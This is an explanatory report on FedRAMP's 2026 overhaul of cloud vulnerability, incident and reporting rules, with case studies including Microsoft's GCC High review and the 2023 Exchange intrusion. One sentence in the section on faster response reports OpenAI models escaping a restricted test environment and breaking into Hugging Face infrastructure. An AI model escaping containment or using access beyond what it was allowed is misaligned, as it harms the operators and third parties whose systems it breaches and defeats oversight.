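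Monthly scans can also find flaws late. If a high-severity flaw becomes public the day after a scan, the provider might not find it until the next scan, about 30 days later. If the 30-day repair deadline starts at discovery, as it did in the 2010 draft, the flaw could remain open for about 60 days without the provider missing a deadline. CISA's separate deadlines for flaws that attackers were known to be exploiting reduced this risk only after CISA added the flaw to its catalogue.

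This slowness was one reason for the change in 2026. On 10 June, CISA issued a directive telling agencies to rank flaws by how exposed they are, whether attackers already exploit them, whether an attack can be automated, and how much damage it could do. The monthly process relies mainly on a general severity score and the age of the flaw, so a flaw on a public login page can start with the same rating as the same flaw on an isolated test server. FedRAMP had planned to make the new rules mandatory in June 2027, but made them mandatory about six months earlier because CISA would not accept a slow transition.

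FedRAMP replaced the plan of action and milestones with a list of accepted weaknesses because providers "mostly used [it] to accept weakness for an extended period of time". This criticism seems fair for entries that stay open indefinitely because the provider can't repair the flaw. It is less convincing for ordinary repairs, because the agencies' triggers for late repairs depend on a list with dates.

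The value of this evidence depends on whether agencies read it. If each of the Securities and Exchange Commission's 30 authorizations came with a one-hour monthly meeting, the agency's staff would spend 30 hours a month in meetings, on top of the time needed to read the files. Larger agencies may have enough people for that, but others probably have to concentrate on a few important services. FedRAMP's guides give no figures on how often agencies review the packages or use the escalation levels, so it is hard to judge how much the threat of escalation speeds up repairs.

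Providers are now moving off the monthly routine at different speeds. FedRAMP's help page *How should cloud service providers transition from the traditional POA&M process* advises them to tell their agencies beforehand and update the charter to cover the new documents and meeting schedule. It also asks them not to email FedRAMP about the switch. FedRAMP's notice of 10 November says it will instead collect information on their progress through a test of the security inboxes that providers must monitor. It is therefore unclear how many offerings still depended on monthly scans in early December 2026.

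## Continuous vulnerability response and quarterly reports

Two sets of FedRAMP rules replace the monthly routine of scanning for vulnerabilities and listing them. Under *Vulnerability Detection and Response*, a provider looks for weaknesses continuously and deals with the dangerous ones within days. Under FedRAMP's *Vulnerability Evaluation and Reporting* (2026), the provider judges how dangerous each weakness is and reports to its agency customers. Both become mandatory for Rev5 and 20x offerings on 7 December 2026.

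### Directive 26-04 and the new dates

FedRAMP first proposed the rules in August 2025, and Rev5 providers could try them from February to May 2026. The rules were originally due to apply from 1 June 2027, with a grace period until 1 January 2028. FedRAMP replaced that schedule with an earlier date in June because of a CISA directive issued that month, Binding Operational Directive 26-04, which requires agencies to fix high-risk flaws quickly and allows them to put off low-risk ones. The new date is the day agencies must start following the directive's time limits.

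Agencies set the time limit for each flaw by answering four yes-or-no questions that cover the directive's factors: known attacks, exposure, automation and potential damage. CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* arranges the questions in a table. CISA (2026) said one reason to hurry is that AI may further shorten the time between the release of a patch and the first attacks.

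The directive doesn't bind contractors, as the law firm Wiley points out in *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026). But it covers cloud services that hold agency data, whether or not they are FedRAMP certified, and the agency must make sure someone meets the deadlines, according to IANS Research's *Prep for CISA’s New Patch Requirements and Timelines* (2026). FedRAMP's rules put the matching duties on the provider, and CISA has confirmed to FedRAMP that a provider that follows these rules will meet or exceed the directive's expectations.

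CISA's 2021 directive on known exploited flaws required agencies to report their progress but set no penalty for missing deadlines, according to SecurityWeek. FedRAMP's new rules do carry penalties. A provider that hasn't adopted them by 7 December can keep its certification only under a corrective action plan, and FedRAMP will notify all agencies. After 7 March 2027, FedRAMP will revoke the certification of any offering that still doesn't follow the rules.

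The quarterly reports and the new incident rules have separate timetables:

| Rules | New certifications | Existing certifications | End of grace period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities, both routes | 7 December 2026 | 7 December 2026 | 7 March 2027 |
| Quarterly report and review, Rev5 | 1 January 2027 | 2 April 2027 | 1 October 2027 |
| Quarterly report and review, 20x | 4 July 2026 | 1 January 2027 | First independent assessment started after 1 January 2027 |
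| Incident reports, Rev5 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 | 1 June 2027 |
| Incident reports, 20x | 4 July 2026 | 1 January 2027 | First independent assessment started after 1 January 2027 |

In November, FedRAMP announced a progress check (notice NTC-0017) as part of the Security Inbox Test for the quarter ending in December. FedRAMP also announced planned corrective action, but had issued no notice of the results by 1 December.

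### Finding weaknesses

The monthly routine dealt mostly with publicly catalogued software flaws. The new rules count many other things as vulnerabilities, such as an out-of-date statement in the provider's Security Decision Record or a failure of the scanner itself. Besides scans, providers must use other suitable sources, which can include penetration tests and bug bounties (payments to outsiders who report flaws). FedRAMP strongly discourages providers from having a compliance department run a separate process just for FedRAMP, unless that process takes its data directly from the parts of the service that maintain security.

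FedRAMP recommends how often providers should look:

| What the provider checks | Class B | Class C | Class D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samples of similar machines | Every 7 days | Every 3 days | Every day |
| Anything likely to drift from its intended state | Every month | Every 14 days | Every 7 days |
| Everything else | Every 6 months | Every month | Every month |

The binding minimums are looser, at least for Rev5. Class C providers must verify and validate their machines every three days on the 20x route, but only once a month on Rev5. On both routes, they must check anything that isn't a machine, such as a written procedure, every three months. So a Rev5 provider could meet every mandatory interval and still check most of its servers monthly, as it did before.

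The new detection rules also loosen the conditions for sampling. A provider may sample "effectively identical" machines unless this would make detection less efficient or effective. The rules don't include the older playbook's conditions on random selection, attestation and approval.

### One flaw at a Class C offering

Suppose a document-sharing service shows previews of uploaded files. On 11 January 2027, the provider's scanner finds a flaw in the preview software that would let an attacker take over a server by uploading a specially made file. The provider should evaluate the flaw within five days, which requires three decisions.

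First, it decides whether an attacker could reach the flaw from the internet. The preview servers have no direct internet connection, but they receive files uploaded from the internet, so the flaw counts as internet-reachable. FedRAMP gives the example of Log4Shell, a 2021 flaw that attackers could often trigger on internal machines with no internet connection of their own.

The provider also decides whether the flaw is likely to be exploitable in practice. It must assume that attackers can automate the attack unless it has evidence that they can't.

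Finally, it estimates the harm to agencies on a scale from N0 (almost certainly none) to N5. A disruptive effect on one agency is N3. A disruptive effect on several agencies, or a debilitating effect on one, is N4, and a debilitating effect on several is N5. FedRAMP's *Initial Outcome of RFC-0031 Updated Incident Communications Procedures* (2026) defines an effect as "disruptive" if it interrupts the service for many users for less than 24 hours or compromises large amounts of federal data, and as "debilitating" if it interrupts the service for most users or compromises most of the federal data.

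The provider finishes its evaluation on 14 January. It finds that the flaw is reachable and exploitable, and rates it N4 because an attacker could read many files from several agencies. The time limits for Class C, counted from the evaluation, are:

| Rating | Exploitable and internet-reachable | Exploitable but not internet-reachable | Not likely exploitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| N5 | 2 days | 4 days | 16 days |
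| N4 | 4 days | 8 days | 64 days |
| N3 | 16 days | 32 days | 128 days |
| N2 | 48 days | 128 days | 192 days |

The provider therefore has four days, until 18 January, to bring the flaw down to a lower rating, though it doesn't have to remove the flaw by then. Because the flaw is exploitable, reachable from the internet and rated above N3, the provider should also report it to agencies as if it were an incident until the rating falls to N3.

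On 17 January, engineers separate the preview servers so that an attacker could reach only one agency's files. The rating drops to N3, which has a limit of 16 days. It is unclear whether those days run from the original evaluation, which would make the deadline 30 January, or from the new rating, which would make it 2 February. On 25 January, the engineers add a filter that rejects the dangerous files before they reach the servers. The flaw is no longer internet-reachable, so the limit rises to 32 days. On 10 February, they remove the flaw by installing the software company's patch.

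If CISA had added this flaw to its catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities, the provider should have removed it by CISA's due date, even if the filter blocked every attack.

The first response is much faster than under the monthly routine, which could leave a serious flaw open for about 60 days without a missed deadline. Under the Class C recommendations, such a flaw could go undetected for about three days if it affected all the sampled servers. The provider would then have five days to evaluate it and four to reduce the danger, or 12 days in total. But the final repair can come later than before. If the deadline restarts with each new rating, the provider could take 4 days to get from N4 to N3, 16 to get to N2 and 48 to get to N1, which has no deadline. The flaw could still be in the software 68 days after the evaluation. Under the older playbook, a high-severity repair was late after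 30 days.

All the limits in the table are recommendations. FedRAMP calls them maximum timeframes in its notice, but the rule says providers "SHOULD" meet them. Providers must, however, report whether a flaw is overdue or likely to become overdue, and explain why.

### Accepted weaknesses

Suppose instead that the company behind the preview software has closed and will never issue a patch. A provider must classify a flaw as an "accepted vulnerability" if it has not removed the flaw, or fully blocked its effects, within 192 days of evaluating it, a period that ends on 25 July 2027 in this example. A provider that already knows it won't meet the limit must classify the flaw as accepted without waiting.

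For each accepted flaw, the provider must report:

- its tracking number, and when and how the provider found it;
- when the provider finished evaluating it;
- whether it is internet-reachable and likely exploitable;
- its current rating;
- why the provider has accepted it;
- anything else that would help agencies judge or reduce their risk.

Unless it has accepted a flaw, the provider must also give the target rating and estimated date of the next reduction. For an accepted flaw, agencies get a reason instead of a repair date. This is more candid than keeping a flaw that is unlikely to be fixed in a plan of action and milestones for years. But the older process also sent many exceptions to an agency for a decision, and the new reporting rules have no such step. The provider accepts the flaw, and each agency then decides whether to keep using the service. Agencies should still keep their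 own plans of action for cloud service flaws that put their systems at risk.

### The monthly and quarterly reports

The new rules still require a monthly report, in which the provider must summarize all its vulnerability work since the previous report in human-readable form. Class C providers should also offer the history as machine-readable data and update it every 14 days. The rules do not require the scanner's raw output.

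The quarterly report is broader. Under FedRAMP's *Collaborative Continuous Monitoring* (2026), a provider at Class B, C or D must send agencies an "Ongoing Certification Report" every three months with high-level summaries of:

1. changes to its certification data, which is the evidence behind the certification;
2. changes to that data planned for at least the next three months;
3. accepted vulnerabilities;
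4. transformative changes to the service;
5. new advice on how to configure and use the service safely;
6. all the agencies that use the product directly;
7. reportable incidents, or a statement that there were none;
8. lessons and changes that resulted from any incidents.

The provider must give agencies a way to send questions about the report, which can be as simple as an email address. The provider then circulates an anonymized summary of the questions and answers. FedRAMP asks providers not to publish at the very beginning, middle or end of a quarter, because agencies that use many cloud services would otherwise receive too many reports at once. Agencies must read every report to see whether the risk they accepted has changed.

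The Quarterly Review, a live meeting, should take place 3 to 10 business days after the report. Class C and D providers must hold one every three months, and Class B providers should. The meeting is open to all agency customers, and the provider should record or transcribe it for those who miss it. The assessor may attend, but the provider should not invite other outsiders without a specific reason, because FedRAMP has found that agencies participate less in front of third parties.

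Meeting quarterly instead of monthly saves agencies time. For the Securities and Exchange Commission, which has 30 authorizations, it would cut meetings from 30 hours a month to about 10, if each meeting still lasts an hour. But the provider chooses which parts of the report to discuss, so an agency has to raise any awkward question itself. Many of the older monthly groups also voted on exceptions, and the rules for the new meeting don't mention votes.

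### Incident reports

Providers used to have one hour to report any security incident, regardless of severity, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026). FedRAMP thought many incidents went unreported because the old rules were too broad and unclear, according to the firm's *FedRAMP Proposes Major Overhaul of Incident Reporting Requirements, Solicits Feedback* (2026).

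FedRAMP's *Incident Evaluation and Communication* now limits the duty to incidents that affect, or are likely to affect, the confidentiality or integrity of federal customer data. An outage that exposes and alters nothing doesn't count. The deadlines depend on the class of the offering and on the same N-ratings that providers use for vulnerabilities:

| Class | First report, N3 to N5 | First report, N2 | First report, N1 | Updates, N3 to N5 | Final report, N3 to N5 |
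|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 6 hours | 1 business day | 1 business day | 1 business day | 3 business days |
| C | 1 hour | 24 hours | 1 business day | 6 hours | 6 hours |
| D | 15 minutes | 1 hour | 1 hour | 3 hours | 3 hours |

A provider that doesn't rate an incident must treat it as N5. The first report should include whatever the provider knows by then, such as a description, a timeline and a list of agencies probably affected.

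Commenters, including trade associations, worried about the short deadlines. FedRAMP replied that it expects modern services to send such notices automatically, and that incidents rated N4 or N5 should almost never happen at a well-built Class C or D service. It compared an N5 event to a hundred-year flood. Its examples were someone maliciously using an administrator's account to destroy a service from within and, in 2026, an AI agent with far too many permissions.

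The 15-minute clock starts only after the provider has concluded that it must report the incident and has completed any optional rating of it. FedRAMP acknowledged that this may be hours or even days after the first signs of trouble. The rules require a "prompt" evaluation but set no fixed deadline for it. FedRAMP wrote that a provider that regularly waits days before evaluating incidents would not be violating the procedures, though FedRAMP expects agencies to reconsider using such a provider.

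FedRAMP did drop one proposal, which would have required providers to report these incidents to CISA as well. Commenters had argued that a provider can't know how much an incident matters to an agency. Stolen files, for example, might be copies of public documents or highly sensitive records. The final rules leave it to the affected agency to report to CISA.

FedRAMP must also periodically review how providers follow the incident rules, and a lack of reports can prompt a review. A provider without proper procedures gets three months to put them in place and may lose its certification if it doesn't.

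### The Security Inbox Test

FedRAMP sends urgent messages to a provider's Security Inbox. According to FedRAMP's *Responding to CISA Emergency and Binding Operational Directives*, it also uses the inbox when it gathers answers to CISA directives for all agencies, and agencies should not contact certified providers separately. FedRAMP's messages about Emergency Directive 25-03, on Cisco devices, systematically failed to reach providers because of neglected inboxes and ticketing systems. FedRAMP responded with rules that took effect on 5 January 2026 and a test every quarter.

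FedRAMP's *Testing Readiness* (2026) reported in April that 80 percent of offerings had responded to a test, and that 93 percent of those had met the deadline. The response rate was 88 percent for High offerings and 77 percent for Moderate offerings, the largest group.

The July 2026 test was the third, and the first after the grace period ended on 1 July. On 7 July, FedRAMP emailed the security contact for every certified offering. The message, FedRAMP's *Emergency Test* (2026), reminded providers to pass emergency messages to a senior security official and gave them until 5 p.m. Eastern Time on 14 July to respond through an online form, using their FedRAMP ID and a unique code. Email replies didn't count. The form also included a confirmation that they would adopt the new vulnerability rules by 7 December and knew about the other deadlines.

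FedRAMP sent reminders to providers that had not responded on 10 July, on 13 July and twice on 14 July, when it also wrote to their sales contacts. It searched its own records for other addresses and asked agency customers to help reach them. 652 offerings (99 percent) responded and 10 failed. On 22 July, FedRAMP named the 10 in a public notice. Seven were Class C and three were Class B. They included offerings from Accenture Federal Services, CGI Federal and Forcepoint, but none from Amazon, Microsoft or Google.

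The ten providers had to send a corrective action plan by 4 August, or FedRAMP would revoke their certifications on 5 August. They had to carry out the plan by 31 August. Providers that had answered late also had to send a plan by 4 August. FedRAMP told all agencies about these late providers but promised not to name them publicly if they met that deadline. As of 1 December, FedRAMP had issued no further notice about whether it had revoked any of the ten certifications.

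This is a rare example in FedRAMP of a recurring test with a clear result and a stated penalty. FedRAMP runs the test itself and gives every offering the same task, so neither the provider nor its assessor has discretion over the result. The rise from 80 to 99 percent suggests that the threat of revocation worked, although repeated reminders and help from agencies may explain some of it. The test is also very easy, since a provider can pass by reading an email and filling in a form within a week. Passing shows that FedRAMP can reach the provider, but not whether its service is secure. Providers have only promised to adopt the vulnerability rules, and FedRAMP has had to ask about progress again.

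### Faster response and less outside comparison

No similar outside test exists for providers' judgments about vulnerabilities. FedRAMP relies on those judgments mainly because most flaws found by scanners or assessors are unlikely to be exploitable in normal operation, so a general severity score is a poor guide to what to fix first. The provider's engineers also know better than an agency which servers an attacker could reach.

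Some companies object that they lack the resources to fix exploitable flaws within days. FedRAMP's director, Pete Waterman, answered in July 2026 that companies that can't fix dangerous flaws quickly should not be allowed to sell to federal agencies (SC Media, *FedRAMP director warns tech companies against selling to federal agencies*, 2026). He said this after OpenAI's models escaped a restricted test environment and broke into parts of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. His answer is reasonable for a buyer that needs security, but the burden will probably be heaviest for small providers, since the largest cloud companies already have large security teams.

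*FedRAMP NTC-0014*, by the assessor firm Coalfire, describes benefits of the change but also reports a different objection, that critics fear a race to satisfy automation and reporting requirements without much better security. This worry is more serious because a provider's own ratings determine its deadlines. In the example above, the provider had four days to act on the flaw in its preview software. It would have had 64 days if it had decided that the flaw was unlikely to be exploitable, or 48 if it had accepted that the flaw was exploitable but rated it N2. Under the older process, it would have started from a public severity score and needed approval to treat the flaw as less severe.

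FedRAMP responds that providers that underrate flaws are more likely to suffer an attack, and that reckless or deliberate misjudgments will count against their certification. But an attack may come years later or never, and someone has to discover a misjudgment before FedRAMP can punish it. FedRAMP can demand more detail about a flaw, including sensitive information, during a review or investigation. The assessor's yearly visit is probably a better opportunity to catch misjudgments, because the assessor could take 20 old ratings and check whether the evidence supported them.

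Agencies get better information about how quickly providers respond. The reports show when the provider found each flaw, when it finished evaluating it and when it reduced the danger, so an analyst can work out how long each step took and compare providers. Ratings are much harder to compare, because two providers may rate the same flaw N2 and N4 and both be right, since their systems differ. An analyst also can't use the required reports to repeat the older check of scan files against the inventory. FedRAMP can require more data or different reports under a corrective action plan or an agreement with an agency, but most agencies will normally see only the provider's own account of what it found.

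## Cases in which the system fell short

FedRAMP certified Microsoft's GCC High even though its own reviewers could not vouch for the product's security. GCC High is a version of Office 365 for sensitive government work, and it includes the email service Exchange Online and the meeting service Teams. The assessor, the sponsoring agency and FedRAMP each have a chance to notice when a provider's account of its own security is incomplete, and all three examined GCC High. *Federal Cyber Experts Thought Microsoft’s Cloud Was “a Pile of Shit”* (Dudley and Burke, 2026), written for the nonprofit newsroom ProPublica, reconstructs the review from internal documents and interviews, several of them with anonymous former officials. There seems to be no official public account to compare with it.

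### Microsoft's GCC High

The Department of Justice sponsored Microsoft's GCC High. The department's rules allow only US citizens to help develop or run its IT systems, unless it grants a waiver, and its specialists believed GCC High could meet that requirement. Microsoft hired an assessor, and Justice did its own evaluation. In early 2020 Melinda Rogers, Justice's deputy chief information officer, approved the service and soon deployed it across the department. The package reached FedRAMP in April.

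FedRAMP was starting to check packages more strictly at the time. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, had found that some agencies' reviews were poor and that FedRAMP had approved many of the resulting packages even though they lacked details.

The reviewers asked Microsoft for data flow diagrams, which show the route data takes between servers and how the system protects it on the way. FedRAMP requires encryption in transit so that someone who intercepts the data can't read it. But software usually has to decrypt data before working on it. An email might pass through a spam filter, a mailbox server and a backup system, and an intruder could read it at each stop. A reviewer can't learn what happens at those stops from a general statement that the service encrypts its traffic.

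Microsoft objected that drawing such diagrams for every service was too difficult, so FedRAMP asked it to start with Exchange Online. Months later the company sent a white paper on its encryption strategy, but it didn't specify where on the route encryption began and ended. FedRAMP then supplied a template showing the level of detail it wanted. Microsoft sent diagrams, but the reviewers never found them detailed enough, and this first review never moved beyond Exchange Online.

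John Bergin, Microsoft's main contact for the review, called the requests a "rock fetching exercise" and said that something was always missing because there was no standard for the drawings. A company spokesperson said Microsoft had found other ways to share the information. The complaint has some merit, since a reviewer with no written standard can keep refusing indefinitely. However, FedRAMP had provided a template, and its reviewers said that Amazon and Google routinely supplied this kind of detail.

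Microsoft may not have had the information in a usable form. Two people who had helped build its government cloud services told ProPublica that Microsoft's engineers had struggled for years to map the products, which are partly built on decades-old code. A more independent assessor could have reported that problem but not solved it.

According to a former FedRAMP reviewer, the assessor Coalfire and its replacement, Kratos, both told FedRAMP privately in 2020 that it was difficult or impossible to get enough information from Microsoft for a proper assessment. FedRAMP had encouraged assessors to pass on concerns that they were unwilling to raise with their clients or put in official reports. In a follow-up article in April 2026, ProPublica reported, again citing a former reviewer, that both firms recommended the product anyway.

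Kratos denies this account. It stands by its assessment, says Microsoft submitted all the required diagrams, and doesn't regard its discussions with FedRAMP as a back channel. Coalfire declined to answer ProPublica's questions, and Microsoft said it didn't know of any back channel. GSA said an assessor with this kind of problem should record it as a formal finding.

If the former reviewer is right, agencies that read the package saw a favorable recommendation but not the private warning. This is the most direct public evidence that dependence on a client's fees affected what assessors wrote, although it comes mainly from one anonymous person. FedRAMP also put Kratos on a corrective action plan because it thought the firm should push Microsoft harder. Kratos disagreed but gave some of its assessors more training.

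In October 2023 FedRAMP's interim director, Brian Conrad, ended the review. His staff had spent 480 hours on it and held 18 detailed technical sessions with Microsoft, but still lacked the diagrams. If Microsoft wanted to continue, it would have to start again.

Microsoft and Justice objected at a meeting that December. Bergin argued that FedRAMP should essentially accept the work that Justice and the assessor had already done. Rogers, by then Justice's chief information officer, supported him. Bergin later told ProPublica that FedRAMP approves the assessors, so if it distrusted Kratos's answers, it should have taken that up with Kratos. His point about who should answer for a weak assessment is reasonable, but even if FedRAMP had disciplined Kratos, the reviewers still would not have known how the system protected its data. A central review also adds little if the reviewers must accept whatever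 the assessor concludes. Microsoft hired Rogers in 2025 and says the hiring was unrelated to her decisions about GCC High.

FedRAMP's new director, Pete Waterman, restarted the review in 2024 with a different team. The team set aside the argument over diagrams and examined Microsoft's evidence, but got through only Exchange Online and Teams. In those two services it found fundamental problems, including with vulnerability scanning and timely repairs. In its summary, the team reported a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture". Microsoft says FedRAMP never gave it this feedback. Bergin called the findings "pretty damning" when ProPublica read them to him.

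FedRAMP nevertheless certified GCC High on 26 December 2024. According to the team's summary, refusal would have affected several agencies already using the service, and approval with conditions was a "better value". The conditions provided for continued government oversight, but the full terms don't appear to be public. Microsoft says it has met them and has stayed within FedRAMP's performance limits for finding, tracking and fixing risks. In a cover report, FedRAMP listed the deficiencies, warned of unknown risks, and urged agencies to study the package and put their questions to Microsoft.

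Asked about the case, GSA said that FedRAMP's role is to make sure agencies have enough information to decide about risk, not to determine whether a service is secure enough. The certification is hard to defend even by that standard, because the reviewers' main complaint was missing information. The best defense is that the cover report told agencies what was missing, but an agency with few security staff could do little with that warning when FedRAMP's own specialists had failed to get the answers in four years.

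### Rejecting a service already in wide use

The number of GCC High users grew greatly between April 2020 and December 2024. Other agencies took the Justice Department's approval as a sign that the service met federal standards. The FedRAMP Marketplace listed it as "in process", which gave it free advertising. The Pentagon required its contractors to use clouds that met FedRAMP's standards, and Microsoft sold GCC High to companies such as Boeing as a service that met those standards. When the review stalled, some contractors worried that they were breaking their contracts, and Pentagon officials called FedRAMP to ask what was happening.

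Each new customer made it more expensive to refuse the service, while the reviewers learned little that was reassuring. If moving each agency to another service costs $20 million, a refusal costs $20 million when the service has one customer and $200 million when it has ten. Reviewers who can say only that the risk is unknown will find the second refusal harder to justify, even though the evidence about security is the same.

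The officials involved also had personal reasons to want approval. Rogers had deployed the service, and without FedRAMP's certification she would have taken much of the blame for a serious breach. Microsoft could sell the service during the review, which reduced its reason to hurry. But the delay also hurt Microsoft, since customers were asking what was wrong, and a Justice official recalled Bergin complaining that the delay kept the company from selling GCC High more widely. So the public record doesn't show that Microsoft stalled on purpose.

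There is a serious argument for FedRAMP's decision to authorize GCC High. Each agency decides for itself whether to use a service, so a refusal would not have removed GCC High from the Justice Department. FedRAMP would have lost its chance to impose conditions, and agencies would have kept using the system without the cover report.

The argument is weaker over the long run. After certification, the main threat FedRAMP can make is revocation, which would disrupt the same agencies it was unwilling to disrupt in 2024, and any that joined later. Buyers may also notice the certification and overlook the cover report. FedRAMP could perhaps have offered a temporary status with a fixed end date, or one that covered only existing customers, until Microsoft supplied the missing details. Dudley and Burke's account doesn't mention either option.

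The 20x route should reduce this problem for new offerings, because a provider can apply before any agency depends on its service. It does not help with the large clouds agencies already use. If AWS US East/West missed the February 2028 deadline, for example, FedRAMP would have to either revoke the certification of a cloud many agencies depend on or give it more time. The July 2026 inbox test is limited evidence of which FedRAMP would choose, because no hyperscaler failed the test.

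### The 2023 Exchange Online intrusion

In May and June 2023, hackers whom investigators linked to China read the email of 22 organizations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China. The hackers downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The best account is the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and private experts that investigated major cyber incidents.

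The hackers had a stolen signing key. When someone logs in to a cloud service, its identity system issues a token, a digital pass that the mail server accepts if it carries a valid signature. Anyone with the signing key can make these tokens. Microsoft had created the key in 2016 for consumer accounts and planned to retire it in March 2021, but postponed its retirement. A second flaw caused Microsoft's business and government email systems to accept tokens signed with the consumer key. The stolen key and this flaw together gave the hackers access to almost any Exchange Online mailbox in the world.

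According to Dudley and Burke, the hackers got into GCC, a cheaper Microsoft government cloud that FedRAMP had already certified. The annual assessment was the safeguard most likely to find the problem, because assessors can ask how a provider stores, limits and replaces its keys. But a key for consumer accounts could easily fall outside the assessment's scope, since an assessor testing a government email service has little reason to ask about it unless someone explains that the two systems are connected. Monthly scans would have been even less likely to help, because they look for known software flaws, and the forged tokens carried a valid signature.

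The Cyber Safety Review Board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. It also found that other cloud companies had security controls that Microsoft lacked. Amazon and Google also hold FedRAMP certifications, so the common baseline probably allowed large differences in how well providers protected their keys.

The State Department discovered the intrusion, and Microsoft did not know about it until State called. State's security staff had written their own rule to search a log of who opened which mailbox, and on 16 June the rule produced several alerts. The activity could have been normal, and the rule had raised false alarms before, but the staff investigated anyway. They had the log only because State paid for a premium license. An agency with a cheaper license would not have had the log, and the monthly packages would not have shown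 that someone was opening its mail.

In September 2023, Microsoft published a post giving a likely cause of the theft. It admitted to the Board in November that the post was inaccurate, but corrected it only on 12 March 2024, after repeated questions. Microsoft still didn't know then how or when the hackers had obtained the key. The Board credited the company with full cooperation, so these gaps were not due to a refusal to share information.

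The Board recommended that cloud companies provide basic audit logs at no extra charge. It also recommended that the government update FedRAMP and create a process for special reviews of certified offerings after especially serious events. The recommendation for special reviews implies that FedRAMP had no established way to re-examine a cloud after such an event.

### China-based engineers on government systems

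In July 2025, ProPublica reported that Microsoft had used engineers in China for nearly a decade to help maintain the Defense Department's cloud systems. The department allows only US citizens, US nationals and permanent residents to handle its sensitive data, so Microsoft had people with US security clearances, called "digital escorts", enter the engineers' commands. An engineer in China would take on a repair job, meet an escort in an online call and send the commands, which the escort would paste into the government system.

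Many of the escorts couldn't judge what they were pasting. One contractor advertised the job at $18 an hour and listed technical skills as desirable but optional. An escort there said its team of about 50 handled hundreds of interactions a month with Microsoft's staff in China. A former Microsoft engineer who had worked on the system said that if a harmful script had an innocent name, the escorts "would have no idea". Microsoft replied that its global staff had no direct access to customer data, that it trained the escorts, and that it had an internal process for reviewing requests. There is no public evidence that any of these engineers harmed a government system.

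The system security plan should have revealed the arrangement. ProPublica obtained a plan that Microsoft submitted to the Defense Department in February 2025. About two-thirds of the way through its 125 pages, Microsoft explained that a screened operator would escort "non-screened personnel" who needed access, but didn't mention that these people could be foreigners working abroad. The Defense Information Systems Agency, the department's IT agency, reviewed and accepted the plan.

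A reader could have asked who the unscreened people were and where they worked, but it seems nobody did. John Sherman, a former chief information officer of the department, called it a "case of not asking the perfect question to the vendor". His description is fair but troubling, because an official can't think of every question in advance. The provider knew the important fact, and its wording was accurate enough that a reviewer checking the plan against the rules might see no contradiction.

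The assessor might have filled the gap. Microsoft said it had hired Kratos for its first FedRAMP and Defense Department approvals and for later annual assessments. It also said it had demonstrated the escort process to Kratos. Kratos said it determines whether a provider has documented its controls accurately. It didn't answer when ProPublica asked whether its assessors knew that the unscreened staff could be foreign.

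Some officials may have known more than was in the plan. A former Microsoft program manager told ProPublica that he had argued directly to FedRAMP's leaders that the company's global workforce posed little risk. Microsoft also says it told Justice officials about foreign engineers before 2020, although it acknowledges that the written plan for GCC High didn't mention them. If these accounts are accurate, a few officials learned this in conversation, but it was never added to the file that later agencies relied on.

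ProPublica found that staff in China also helped maintain GCC, a cloud that FedRAMP had approved at the Moderate level and that parts of the Justice, Treasury and Commerce departments used. This did not necessarily violate a FedRAMP requirement, because the citizenship rule that made the arrangement awkward for the Pentagon was the Defense Department's own.

The government reacted quickly once the practice was public. Microsoft said within weeks that it had stopped using China-based engineers on Defense Department systems. According to ProPublica, in August 2025 the department sent Microsoft a letter of concern about a "breach of trust", opened an investigation, and ordered a new outside audit, the results of which do not appear to be public. ProPublica also reported that the department changed its cloud rules in September. Only staff from "non-adversarial countries" may now work on its systems,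 and escorts must understand the technology they supervise. Providers must also keep logs that identify the escort, the engineer, the engineer's country and the commands they ran. An auditor can use these logs to check what happened without relying on the description in the plan.

### Hiding weaknesses from an assessor

The GCC High and escort cases mostly involved incomplete information, but US prosecutors have also charged someone with deliberate deception. In December 2025, the U.S. Department of Justice's *Senior Manager for Government Contractor Charged in Cybersecurity Fraud Scheme* (2025) announced that a grand jury had indicted a former senior manager at a contractor in Virginia. Dudley and Burke identify her as a former Accenture employee. She has pleaded not guilty, and the allegations remain unproven.

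According to the indictment, the manager claimed from March 2020 to at least November 2021 that a cloud platform met the FedRAMP High baseline, despite repeated warnings that it lacked required access controls, logging and monitoring. Prosecutors say she hid these weaknesses from assessors in 2020 and 2021, and told colleagues to conceal the system's true state during tests and demonstrations. FedScoop reported that she oversaw the platform's assessments and continuous monitoring, and that at least six agencies were customers, including the Army and the State Department.

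If the charges are true, the same person controlled much of what assessors saw during their visits and what agencies received between visits. Testing the live system should have exposed at least some of the weaknesses. For instance, an assessor can log in, perform an action, and ask to see the record of it. A demonstration that the provider's staff prepare and run is much weaker evidence. The public summary doesn't specify which tests the assessors did themselves or whether they noticed anything wrong.

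The manager faces two counts of wire fraud, one of major government fraud and two of obstructing a federal audit. The maximum sentence is 20 years per count of wire fraud and five per count of obstruction. The obstruction charges matter for the whole program because the people she allegedly misled included private assessors. A conviction on those counts would suggest that deceiving an assessor can carry criminal penalties similar to those for deceiving a government auditor. Such penalties would be a much stronger deterrent than losing a certification, but a slow one, since the indictment came four years after the alleged scheme ended.

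### Agencies that could not show they had read the evidence

Even complete and honest reports are useful only if agencies read them. In *Selected Agencies Need to Better Protect Cloud Data* (2026), GAO examined two cloud systems at each of four agencies: the State, Transportation and Veterans Affairs departments and the Small Business Administration. GAO asked the agencies for documents showing that they had monitored the systems, and counted a task as fully done only if the documents proved it.

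| Monitoring task | Systems with full evidence (out of 8) |
|---|---|
| Make and carry out a monitoring plan | 7 |
| Review the provider's reports | 6 |
| Use tools to manage vulnerabilities | 6 |
| Collect and review audit logs | 5 |
| All four tasks | 3 |

The two systems with no evidence of report reviews belonged to the State Department and the Small Business Administration. Both were platforms on which agencies build their own applications, so a weakness in either could affect several programs. State Department officials told GAO that they held no monthly monitoring meetings with their platform's provider. They said that another department program covered the system, but didn't supply the additional information they promised.

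State caught the 2023 intrusion by studying its own logs, but monitoring one important service well evidently doesn't guarantee the same attention to others. Veterans Affairs reviewed its providers' reports for both systems but couldn't show that it collected or reviewed the audit logs.

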